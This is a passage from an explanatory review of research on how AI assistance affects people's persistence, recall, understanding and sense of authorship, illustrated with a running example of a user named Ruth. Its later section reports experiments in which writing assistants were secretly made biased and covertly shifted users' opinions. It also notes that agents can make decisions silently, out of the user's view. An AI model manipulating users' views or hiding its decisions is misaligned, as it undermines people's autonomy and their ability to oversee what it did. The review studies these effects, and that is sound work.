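None of Shaw and Nave's experiments measured what people could do afterwards. Measuring that requires an unaided test, taken after the AI has been withdrawn.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used such tests, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and get one. The control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems. The session took about 13 minutes. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

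The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table gives the results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Task | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | *d* | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
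| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. The check therefore tended to remove more weak solvers from the control group than from the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups later lost a sidebar. With these changes, the effect shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable.

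The AI group is very unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. They had missed some practice, though, since the control group had just worked through about a dozen problems unaided. They were also less willing to try. In each experiment, the gap between the groups in skipped problems was roughly half the gap in solved problems, so giving up could explain up to half of the difference in solved problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder.

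How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted answers may have been less motivated to begin with, although they had done about as well as the others on the first test.

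All of these tests took place immediately after people lost access to the AI, so the effect might fade within an hour. Rismanchian and colleagues summarize a longer trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better in mathematics practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a version designed to tutor students rather than answer for them reduced the harm.

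### What has happened to real students

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for similar losses in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to read and move a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. On a college placement test, students had not become quicker at word problems when someone was supervising them, which suggests that the fall was not simply due to students solving such problems faster on their own.

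The researchers then examined 6,698 answers that students gave under supervision on that placement test. The odds of getting a word problem right, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25 percent over the same period. If students would otherwise have got 60 percent of word problems right, they would now get about 53 percent. The estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. Among students who took the test without supervision, the odds rose by 85 percent. Students who use AI whenever nobody is watching would produce this pattern, and it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students themselves that would push the two results in opposite directions.

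But the researchers never observed anyone using AI. The study times and the test answers also come from different groups of students, so nobody can link a particular student's wrong answers to copied homework. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much less disruption in the records of 138,386 students at an American university. If students were using AI to get good grades without learning, grades should have risen faster in courses that rely on take-home work than in courses that rely on supervised exams. The researchers found no robust effect of ChatGPT's arrival. Depending on how they accounted for the pandemic, grades in the take-home courses either did not change detectably or rose slightly, and they ruled out an average rise of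 more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale.

Studies at an Israeli university and a Texas university found rising grades. The Decoder reported that the Texas study, by Chirikov, found more A grades in courses with more AI-exposed work but no change for oral presentations. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues argue that the three studies mostly agree on the size of the effect, and say they consider it too small to worry about.

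Steady grades are weak evidence that students are still learning as much. A student who hands in an AI's essay may get the same grade as she would for her own but learn less. Instructors have also been moving back towards supervised assessment since the pandemic, which could hide some of AI's effect on grades. Test scores from before college still predict grades in the take-home courses about as well as they used to. This is better evidence against wholesale copying, because the link would probably weaken if chatbots were doing most of the work.

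Two sections of an economics course offer a more direct comparison because both took the same exams. UMass Amherst reports that the 29 students in one section could use AI with guidance and had to disclose it, while the 28 in the other could not use it. There was no measurable difference in exam scores. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but guided use did no obvious damage.

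Publication bias is also a concern, because studies that find no harm from AI may never be published. Two meta-analyses of AI and learning checked for this, and both found that AI helped on average. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found a small benefit and no sign of publication bias. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which covers mathematics, estimated a benefit of *g* = 0.50 after adjusting for possible bias, but the plausible range was 0 to 0.72 and the evidence against bias was weak.

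These averages needn't contradict the fraction experiments. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues note that AI tutors designed to guide students through problems have improved the students' later unaided work. Open access to AI during graded work tends to worsen it. But there are still few experiments of either kind, so a handful of unpublished results could change these conclusions.

### Why people don't notice

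Students at Zumel Dumlao's university reported understanding their courses about as well as before. These reports are less reassuring than they seem because people don't judge their own understanding accurately after getting help.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) asked some people to search the internet for explanations of everyday questions. Those people then rated their own ability to explain unrelated topics higher than people who had not searched rated theirs. The searches couldn't have taught them anything about the unrelated topics, so they seem to have mistaken what they could look up for what they knew.

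People can also be overconfident when they use AI. Fernandes and colleagues (2026) let people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than an earlier group who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65 without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

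Adhikari attributes this partly to fluency. An AI's explanation is clear, and readers can mistake that clarity for their own understanding. They may also recognize every term and assume they could have written the explanation themselves. The paper offers a theory rather than an experiment, and it began with personal experience. While working on a thesis, Adhikari spent hours questioning chatbots and came away with a vivid sense of having done research, but could not explain much of the material without help.

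People can also underestimate their own abilities. Liu and colleagues suggest that those who never work through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of. Ruth may overestimate how well she understands the AI's page while underestimating what she could have written herself. She would then have no reason to study the page and a reason to ask the AI again next time. Nothing corrects either mistake while she has the AI. She learns how little she understands about the funding only when the caller asks about the sales tax.

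## What people recall and understand of work an AI finished

The caller from the council member's office will ask Ruth about a particular page. Experiments with word lists and fraction problems give only a rough idea of how she would do, because participants didn't have to answer for work with their own name on it. A few researchers have now tested people on the essay or program they had just produced with AI.

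### Quoting one's own essay

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools, and everyone stayed in the same group throughout. The researchers also interviewed the writers and asked them, among other things, to quote from their essays.

The ChatGPT users quoted their essays significantly less accurately than the people who used a search engine or no tools, and those two groups did about equally well. In *Comment on*, a critique of the experiment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) see this as a problem for Kosmyna and colleagues' argument that the more people delegate, the worse the mental effects, because the search users also relied on a tool and their quoting didn't suffer. But this is much what the generation effect would predict, since people who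 look up facts still have to compose the sentences they were later asked to quote.

Quoting is also a poor test of whether people understood their essays, as Stanković and colleagues point out. They add that a chatbot's sentences may be more complicated than a student's and so harder to recite, and that Kosmyna and colleagues don't explain in enough detail how they matched quotations to essays. The interviewers also asked people about the argument of their essays, which would have been a much better test, but Kosmyna and colleagues don't report results from that question.

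The sample is also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual but less strict standard, an 80 percent chance, would take about 100. Small experiments miss many real effects, and the effects they do detect tend to look larger than they are, so the real difference in quoting may be smaller than the one Kosmyna and colleagues measured.

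### What the brain recordings can show

The experiment became famous for its brain recordings. While people wrote, Kosmyna and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They calculated how closely the signals at different electrodes were related, a measure called connectivity. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in search users and weakest in ChatGPT users. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT users were less mentally engaged, and they called the long-term harm "cognitive debt", meaning a decline in the person's own thinking. Software researchers usually use the term for a gap in understanding of a particular piece of work.

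Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists soon warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković and colleagues give some reasons for caution. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so the count doesn't measure overall brain activity. In the beta frequency band, more of these connections were stronger in the ChatGPT users than in the people without tools. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 analyses, enough to produce about 50 false positives by chance. They say they corrected for this where they made multiple comparisons, but their critics couldn't work out exactly how.

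Even if the pattern is real, a difference in understanding may not explain it. Reading a chatbot's paragraph is a different activity from composing one, so brain activity would probably differ even if both writers understood their essays equally well. Lower connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy or weaker motivation. Asking people questions about their essays is a more informative way to find out what they understood.

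### The eighteen people who came back

Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had been using ChatGPT wrote alone and those who had been writing alone used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. This would be important if it were a lasting effect of three sessions with a chatbot.

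The design can't establish this, because two of the groups needed for the comparison did not exist.

| | Writes alone in session 4 | Uses ChatGPT in session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT before | Tested | Nobody |
| Wrote alone before | Nobody | Tested |

The two groups differed both in what they had done before and in what they were doing now, so a difference between them could come from either. Comparing people with their own earlier sessions doesn't solve the problem, because everyone was returning to a topic they had already written about, and a familiar topic may take less effort whatever the tool. The former ChatGPT users were also writing alone for the first time in the experiment. The researchers could have separated these explanations by including people who returned to a familiar topic but stayed in their original condition.

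The memory results from this session are contradictory. One part of the paper reports that people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than those who had switched to ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues report the opposite in their discussion, and their abstract also credits the new ChatGPT users with better recall. If the first result is right, former ChatGPT users could quote their essays again as soon as they wrote their own sentences, which would be reassuring.

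Kosmyna told Education Week (2025) that the session could mean timing matters, and that people might benefit more from AI if they collected their thoughts first. The session's 18 participants are enough to suggest this idea, but testing it would take a different experiment.

### Remembering one's own code

Researchers can question people about a program more precisely than about an essay, because each part of a program does a specific thing. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* gave first-year computer science students three short C programming problems and up to 30 minutes to solve them. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT-4.5 and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off.

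Afterwards the students answered ten open questions without seeing their code, some about general programming ideas and others about details of their own solutions. Three markers scored every answer without knowing who had used ChatGPT. The students answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

| | ChatGPT | Google | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% | 1.24 |
| Recall, immediately | 41% | 53% | 0.71 |
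| Recall, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% | 0.77 |

The ChatGPT students wrote much better programs than the Google students but remembered less about them. Their recall scores were 12 points lower within minutes of finishing and 13 points lower two days later, by which time the ChatGPT students had lost two points and the Google students one. Because the gap was almost as large at the start, the ChatGPT students had probably taken in less while they were working, rather than forgotten more afterward.

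This conclusion is reasonable but shaky on forgetting, because neither group forgot much and there was little to compare. The students also knew a follow-up was coming, and the first quiz let them practice recalling exactly what the second one tested. In the word experiments, the advantage of producing something grew by about seven points after a day. It might have grown here too if the students, like Ruth, had heard nothing for a week and then taken one surprise test.

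The Google students also spent longer on the problems, about 24 minutes on average compared with 16. On the hardest problem they took nearly twice as long, and three ChatGPT students finished it in under a minute. Perhaps people remember more of what they spend longer on. The researchers deliberately didn't adjust for time, because working faster is one of ChatGPT's effects. Adjusting would have tested instead whether students would still remember less if ChatGPT saved them no time. Nobody tested what would happen if the ChatGPT students spent the eight minutes they saved reading through their code.

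Both groups of students noticed that the problems were getting harder, but the Google students' ratings of their own mental effort rose more. The researchers also tracked pupil size and heart rate and found no clear difference, although they had to discard most of the heart data.

The first quiz question asked students for a line of their own code. Immediately after the task, 85 percent of the Google students and 48 percent of the ChatGPT students could recall one accurately. Two days later, the figures were 65 and 45 percent. By then, 41 percent of the ChatGPT students couldn't recall even part of a line, compared with 4 percent of the Google students. The researchers ran no statistical tests on this question alone.

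The average for the ChatGPT group combines two different ways of using ChatGPT. Fifteen of the 29 students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The researchers didn't plan to compare these two groups and report no separate recall scores for them. Another student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it for hints and questions instead of solutions. The hints kept returning to the same points, the student never reached the third problem, and the researchers left that student out of the analysis.

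### Understanding one's own code

A person can remember a line of code without knowing what it does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both recall and understanding. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a game like tic-tac-toe, played on a five-by-five board with two symbols per turn. Half of the students had a coding agent, an AI system that edits the user's files directly. The user sees the proposed edits and accepts or rejects them.

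The other half of the students also had AI, a chatbot that ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, but could not see their code. It answered syntax questions with short generic examples and was instructed to refuse to build parts of the project, so the students had to write the code themselves or adapt the examples. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of AI help, and the students with the chatbot may have understood their code better or worse than they would have with no AI.

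After up to 50 minutes, everyone answered questions about their own code. Another model, GPT-5.2, had written the questions from each student's files. Some tested recall by asking which names appeared in the code or which of two equivalent snippets was the student's. Others showed a piece of the student's code and asked what it was for or what would happen if someone changed it. For example, the page has an element labeled "status" that shows whose turn it is. If someone changed only that label to "game-status", the program could no longer find the element and the display would stop updating.

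| Question | Agent | Restricted chatbot | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which snippet is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would this change do? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Students chose between two snippets, so guessing would average 50 percent. Those who used the agent did not do much better than that at recognizing code they had handed in a few minutes earlier.

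The last row is surprising because predicting what a change would do is part of comprehension, and here the agent's users did as well as everyone else. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how the website behaves. The questions don't seem too easy, since the chatbot users found them the hardest of the four kinds. It may matter more that the students could see the relevant snippet, because someone who knows how web pages work can probably predict what a new label would do without knowing this particular program.

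The same explanation should apply to the purpose questions, where students could also see the snippet, but the agent's users did much worse on those. Part of the reason may be that the groups were reading different code. The agent's users had JavaScript files of about 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, and among the agent's users, those with shorter files scored higher. The researchers compared samples of the questions and saw no difference in difficulty between the groups. The gap in comprehension also remained after they accounted for how complete each student's game was. Both checks help, but neither rules out the possibility that longer code is harder to explain.

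Programming knowledge mattered in both groups. Among those who used the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less well.

The agent's users noticed that they understood less. Across both groups, students who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. People who had searched the internet or used ChatGPT to solve logic problems judged themselves much less accurately. People may find it easier to notice that they can't read a program than that they can't explain an argument in plain English.

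### Adding to the code afterwards

Balepur and colleagues then asked the students to add three features to their own games in 20 minutes: a new way to win, colored symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, so nobody could have AI write the features for them, but they still had some AI help.

The agent's users did about as well as the chatbot users. They were an estimated 4 percentage points ahead, but the data are compatible with anything from 16 points behind to 24 points ahead. The agent's users had also started with better programs, and when the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of each student's first version, the chatbot users came out ahead.

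A further analysis suggests that better starting code added about 18 points to the agent users' results on the new task and weaker comprehension subtracted about 20, so the two effects roughly canceled out. Other differences between the groups added about 6 points.

The unadjusted result is fairer for somebody deciding whether to use an agent, because better starting code is a real benefit of using one. The adjusted result helps explain why the benefit didn't last, but it is less reliable. Most of the agent's users finished the first task successfully, so the few with poor first versions may have been unusual in some way, such as being careless or in a hurry. Comparing them with chatbot users who had equally poor first versions isn't a comparison of similar people. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for programming knowledge, which removes some of this problem. The ChatGPT recall researchers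 avoided it by choosing not to adjust for time.

### Learning a new tool with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether people who use AI to get a job done learn the tools they are using. All 52 participants wrote Python at least weekly, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half could also consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution.

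Balepur and colleagues gave their control group a chatbot because people told to work without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people in the no-AI group did so. In the second, about a quarter did, despite explicit warnings. For the main experiment, Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and watched recordings of people's screens.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, a fairly large effect (*d* = 0.74). The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four people without AI did not.

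The quiz covered how Trio works in general, so it didn't test whether people understood the programs they had produced. A developer might know exactly what her 20 lines do but fail a question about how Trio handles errors, or know Trio well but have forgotten what she produced. The experiment is therefore better evidence about skill than about how well people understand their own work.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on those that asked people to read code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three, compared with one in the AI group. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing those meant learning an idea that later appeared in the quiz. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after the fact and didn't control how many errors people met.

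From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| What people did | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
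| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33 percent. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people who had no AI. The two highest scorers let AI write the code, as did the four who delegated everything, but then asked questions about it until they understood it. This resembles the self-explanation that helped physics students, except that here the AI gave the explanations in response to the person's questions.

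The table doesn't reliably rank the methods, because two people are too small a sample and, as in the fraction experiments, everyone chose how to use the AI. The high scorers may have been stronger to begin with. Asking for explanations also had no obvious benefit among Balepur and colleagues' agent users. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64 percent on comprehension, while the nine who phrased their requests in technical terms averaged 74 percent. Some students used more than one approach, so the groups overlap.

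Shen and Tamkin also compared people who pasted the AI's code with people who typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. Copying out the code apparently helped very little, as we would expect if producing something helps only because of the thinking it requires.

### When researchers found no difference

Some experiments have found no loss of comprehension. Oertel and colleagues describe one by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 developers worked with or without AI and showed no major difference in comprehension. But developers who let the AI lead did well while they had it and struggled with questions about the code and with new tasks. When Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing program, the AI assistant GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding of the program. Participants who often checked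 its work tended to understand more.

Novices may not always learn less when they use AI, either. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* describes an early experiment with people learning introductory Python, in which AI improved their coding and had no significant effect on what they retained immediately or a week later.

These results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If Alakmeh and colleagues split their 21 developers into two nearly equal groups, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, so not detecting one is weak evidence that there was none.

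Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. In a pilot with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found a very large effect on quiz scores (*d* = 1.7). In the main experiment, with 52 people, the effect was less than half that size. They had changed the instructions in between, which may account for some of the drop. But they had also expected a smaller effect, and halved the pilot's estimate when planning the main experiment because small pilots often exaggerate. The same caution applies to the experiments on essays and student code, which had about 18 to 29 people in each group.

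### Wording, content and understanding

The strongest evidence is that people remember the wording less well when AI finishes their work. People who used AI were worse at quoting their essays and recalling lines of code. Those who used an agent were much worse at recognizing their own snippets, the largest effect in any of the main experiments. Different teams found this with different materials. It is the least surprising loss, because people have little reason to remember words they didn't choose. It is also usually the least important, since Ruth's caller, for example, won't ask her to repeat the exact wording.

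There is reasonably good evidence that people remember less of the content of work an AI finished. The main support is the ten-question quiz on C programs, because it also covered how the programs worked and produced the same result twice, though it mixed those questions with one about exact wording. The agent's users also remembered fewer of the names in their code, but that difference was smaller. Nobody has yet shown that people remember less when they spend as long on AI-assisted work as they would have spent working alone.

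The results on comprehension conflict. Agent users were worse at explaining what their code was for but no worse at predicting the effect of a change. Shen and Tamkin's developers had trouble with debugging questions, but those questions were about a library, not their own programs. Oertel and colleagues' participants searched their own code for planted errors and found 11 percent more when they had written it without AI. People who accept what the AI gives them without working through it seem likely to understand it less well, but this is much less certain for AI users in general.

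Researchers had little earlier work to build on. Oertel and colleagues went through a survey of 95 experiments on understanding code and found none that had tested people on code they had written themselves. Researchers had less reason to run such tests when writing a program more or less guaranteed that its author had thought about it.

None of these experiments studied people who started with an idea of their own, as Ruth did. The programmers worked from somebody else's specification, and the essay writers responded to set topics. Ruth had believed in free buses for years before she opened the chat window. That might help her, because she can connect the AI's nine points to something she already knows and cares about. It might also make her less careful, because she has little reason to check the reasoning behind a page she agrees with.

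## Who contributed what, and what users remember of it

If the caller asks Ruth which parts of the page were hers, we can check her memory only if we already know who contributed what. We can start by sorting the eleven points into Ruth's two and the AI's nine, but some contributions are harder to assign. For example, the AI decided to base the argument on poorer riders, but it might not have done so if Ruth hadn't mentioned them.

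### Tracing who shaped the goal

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) present COTRACE, a method for estimating how much a person and an AI each shaped what they were trying to produce. Earlier tools mostly examine the finished text to infer who typed it. They would miss the chatbot's contribution if a student typed every word of an essay but took its thesis from a chatbot.

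COTRACE treats a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements, written $g = (o, R)$. The outcome is the thing the two sides want to produce, such as a page arguing for free buses. A requirement is the smallest condition on it that someone can check with a yes or no, such as "the page includes both of Ruth's reasons". The analysis of a saved conversation has four stages, and AI models do most of the work:

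1. A model splits each message into single actions, such as requesting or drafting, and identifies the outcomes. It labels an action "shaper" if it proposes an idea, condition or direction, "executor" if it carries one out, and "other" if it does neither.
2. A model lists the requirements for each outcome and records which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. A model judges how strongly each action influenced each requirement. An action that explicitly concerns the requirement has direct influence and scores 4 or 5. An action that only provided context for it has indirect influence and scores 1 to 3.
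4. The program adds up the scores.

Indirect influence is common in ordinary conversations. A user might read a chatbot's draft, notice that it is too formal, and ask for a friendlier one. The user created that requirement, but the draft prompted it.

The contribution of person or AI $p$, acting in role $\rho$, to requirement $r$ is

$$M(p, \rho, r) = \sum_{a \in A_p} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{role}(a) = \rho]\, I(a \to r).$$

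$A_p$ is everything that $p$ did in the conversation, and $I(a \to r)$ is the influence score of action $a$ on requirement $r$. The term in bold is 1 if the action has the role in question and 0 otherwise. Ruth's contribution to a requirement as a shaper is therefore the sum of the scores of only her shaping actions. Adding the results for all the requirements gives her total for the page.

Suppose the AI had sent Ruth a short note with the page, explaining that the page should name a way to replace the fare revenue, and that it should base its argument on poorer riders because free fares do little to reduce driving. The shaping scores below are invented.

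| Requirement | Ruth | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Argue that city buses should be free | 5 | 0 |
| Include both of Ruth's reasons | 5 | 0 |
| Name a way to replace the fares | 2 | 5 |
| Rest the case on poorer riders, not on less driving | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

Ruth gets 2 points for the third requirement because her question about costs prompted it, and 3 for the fourth because poorer riders were one of her reasons. She did 60 percent of the shaping overall, but the AI did two-thirds of the shaping for the last two requirements. The AI would also get all the executor points because it wrote the page.

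Ruth gets sixty percent, though she supplied only two of the eleven points, because COTRACE doesn't count the content of a page as a requirement. When the AI came up with the paratransit rule and the example of Aubagne, it was carrying out her request. The score therefore measures who decided what the page should do, not who thought of the arguments in it. It also adds up rough ratings, so two weak hints rated 2 each count as much together as one explicit request rated 4.

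### Who shaped 638 real conversations

Kim and colleagues applied COTRACE to 638 conversations between people and chatbots about writing, programming, data analysis and planning. The models did 11 to 26 percent of the work of shaping goals, depending on the type of task, and nearly all of the work of carrying them out. Their share of the shaping grew as the goals became more specific. They rarely set the overall outcome, but they introduced many individual requirements, especially in programming and data analysis.

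The researchers also analyzed conversations with autonomous agents, which can act without consulting the user first. The table gives the percentage of requirements that came from the AI.

| Task | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which AI models played both the user and the assistant. Assistants that had to send a message before every action contributed directly to 43 percent of the requirements, compared with 25 percent for agents, which could act without sending a message. This result is surprising because agents have more freedom. The researchers conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals.

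But COTRACE only counts requirements that someone states. If an agent silently drops the argument about driving, it has made the same decision as a chatbot that announces it, but the conversation contains nothing to count. The figures for agents could be low partly because their decisions are harder to see.

Another simulation is closer to Ruth's situation. When the researchers prompted the simulated users to be vague about what they wanted, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent. This suggests that the less developed an idea is, the more the AI decides, though real people may not behave like simulated ones.

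The figures for real conversations come from older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may well shape more. They also depend on the judgments of another AI, mainly GPT-5.2. One of the researchers checked samples of these judgments and found 92 to 97 percent of them correct. Most of the mistakes about influence credited the wrong side, sometimes by giving users the main credit for details that the AI in the conversation had worked out from a broad goal. In conversations that start with half-formed ideas, this mistake would make the AI's share look too small.

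Kim and colleagues also had ten people plan trips with a chatbot, rate how much they and the chatbot had each contributed, and rate this again after seeing COTRACE's analysis. The second time, they rated their own share of the execution 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Their ratings of who had shaped the plans changed much less on average. One participant agreed with the final plan but realized that the AI had made many of the small decisions. However, the sample was very small, and seeing the scores may have influenced the new ratings.

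Another participant reasonably objected that COTRACE gave them no credit for execution, although they had thought about the AI's suggestions and chosen among them. A person can do a lot of thinking that never appears in the chat.

### When the AI's page changes the user's opinion

A saved conversation also doesn't show whether the user's views have changed. Ruth began with an opinion about buses, and the AI's page could have changed it slightly.

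In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers split these people into two groups and secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue that social media is good for society and the other's to argue that it is bad.

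People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. (This comes from a logistic regression, so it probably means twice the odds, which would raise the control group's 28 percent of sentences to about 44 percent, not 56.) In a survey afterward, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. This effect is small (*d* = 0.22), and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction (*d* = 0.19).

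The participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote more in line with the assistant's view, so they weren't simply accepting text to finish quickly. Few of them noticed the bias. Only 10 percent said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30 percent when it disagreed.

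Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have made them stick to it. Since they assigned people to the groups at random, they can estimate the average effect, but they can't tell which individuals changed their minds. At the end, they asked people what they had believed beforehand, and even those answers differed slightly depending on which assistant people had used. Some people may therefore have misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one, which would make the change harder for them to notice.

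Later experiments addressed the missing measurement. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand, and the control group's opinions did not shift. The suggestions also changed people's minds more than a plain list of arguments did, so reading new arguments can't fully explain the shift.

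*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and the records of 1,291 writing sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they thought. The writers then stopped searching their own memories for ideas and began judging whether they agreed with the AI's. Topics raised in a suggestion were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Mor Naaman of Cornell worked on all of these studies of biased suggestions, so it would be useful for an unconnected team to repeat them.

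The researchers deliberately made these assistants biased, and the suggestions interrupted people while they wrote. Ruth instead asked an AI to argue for something she already believed, and it gave her a whole page at once. The page probably didn't turn her against free buses, but it may have made her more certain than her two reasons justify.

The page probably makes her look more certain in any case. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to write paragraphs about political issues and then edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Other people judged both versions without knowing which was which. The writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme (by 4.5 points) in the AI's version. The AI changed readers' impressions about twice as much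 when it worked from a rating or a few bullet points instead of a full paragraph. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they edited the AI's paragraphs only 23 percent of the time. They preferred them to their own in 63 percent of cases, most often saying that the AI's version better reflected their opinion.

Röttger and colleagues did not measure whether the writers' own opinions changed. But if someone's opinion moves towards what the AI wrote, it becomes much harder to say which parts of the argument were theirs. Ruth might honestly remember that she always believed the city should tax businesses to pay for buses.

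### How people work out where an idea came from

According to the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993, people usually work out where a memory came from when they recall it, rather than storing a label for its source. They judge by qualities of the memory such as what they saw or heard, where they were, how they felt and what they were thinking at the time. Ruth will probably conclude that she read a paragraph about paratransit if she remembers how it looked on her screen, but that the idea was hers if she remembers puzzling over who can't afford the fare.

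People usually make these judgments quickly and automatically. They can check a judgment more carefully, for instance by asking themselves how they could have known about a federal rule, but they may not bother or may be too busy with something else.

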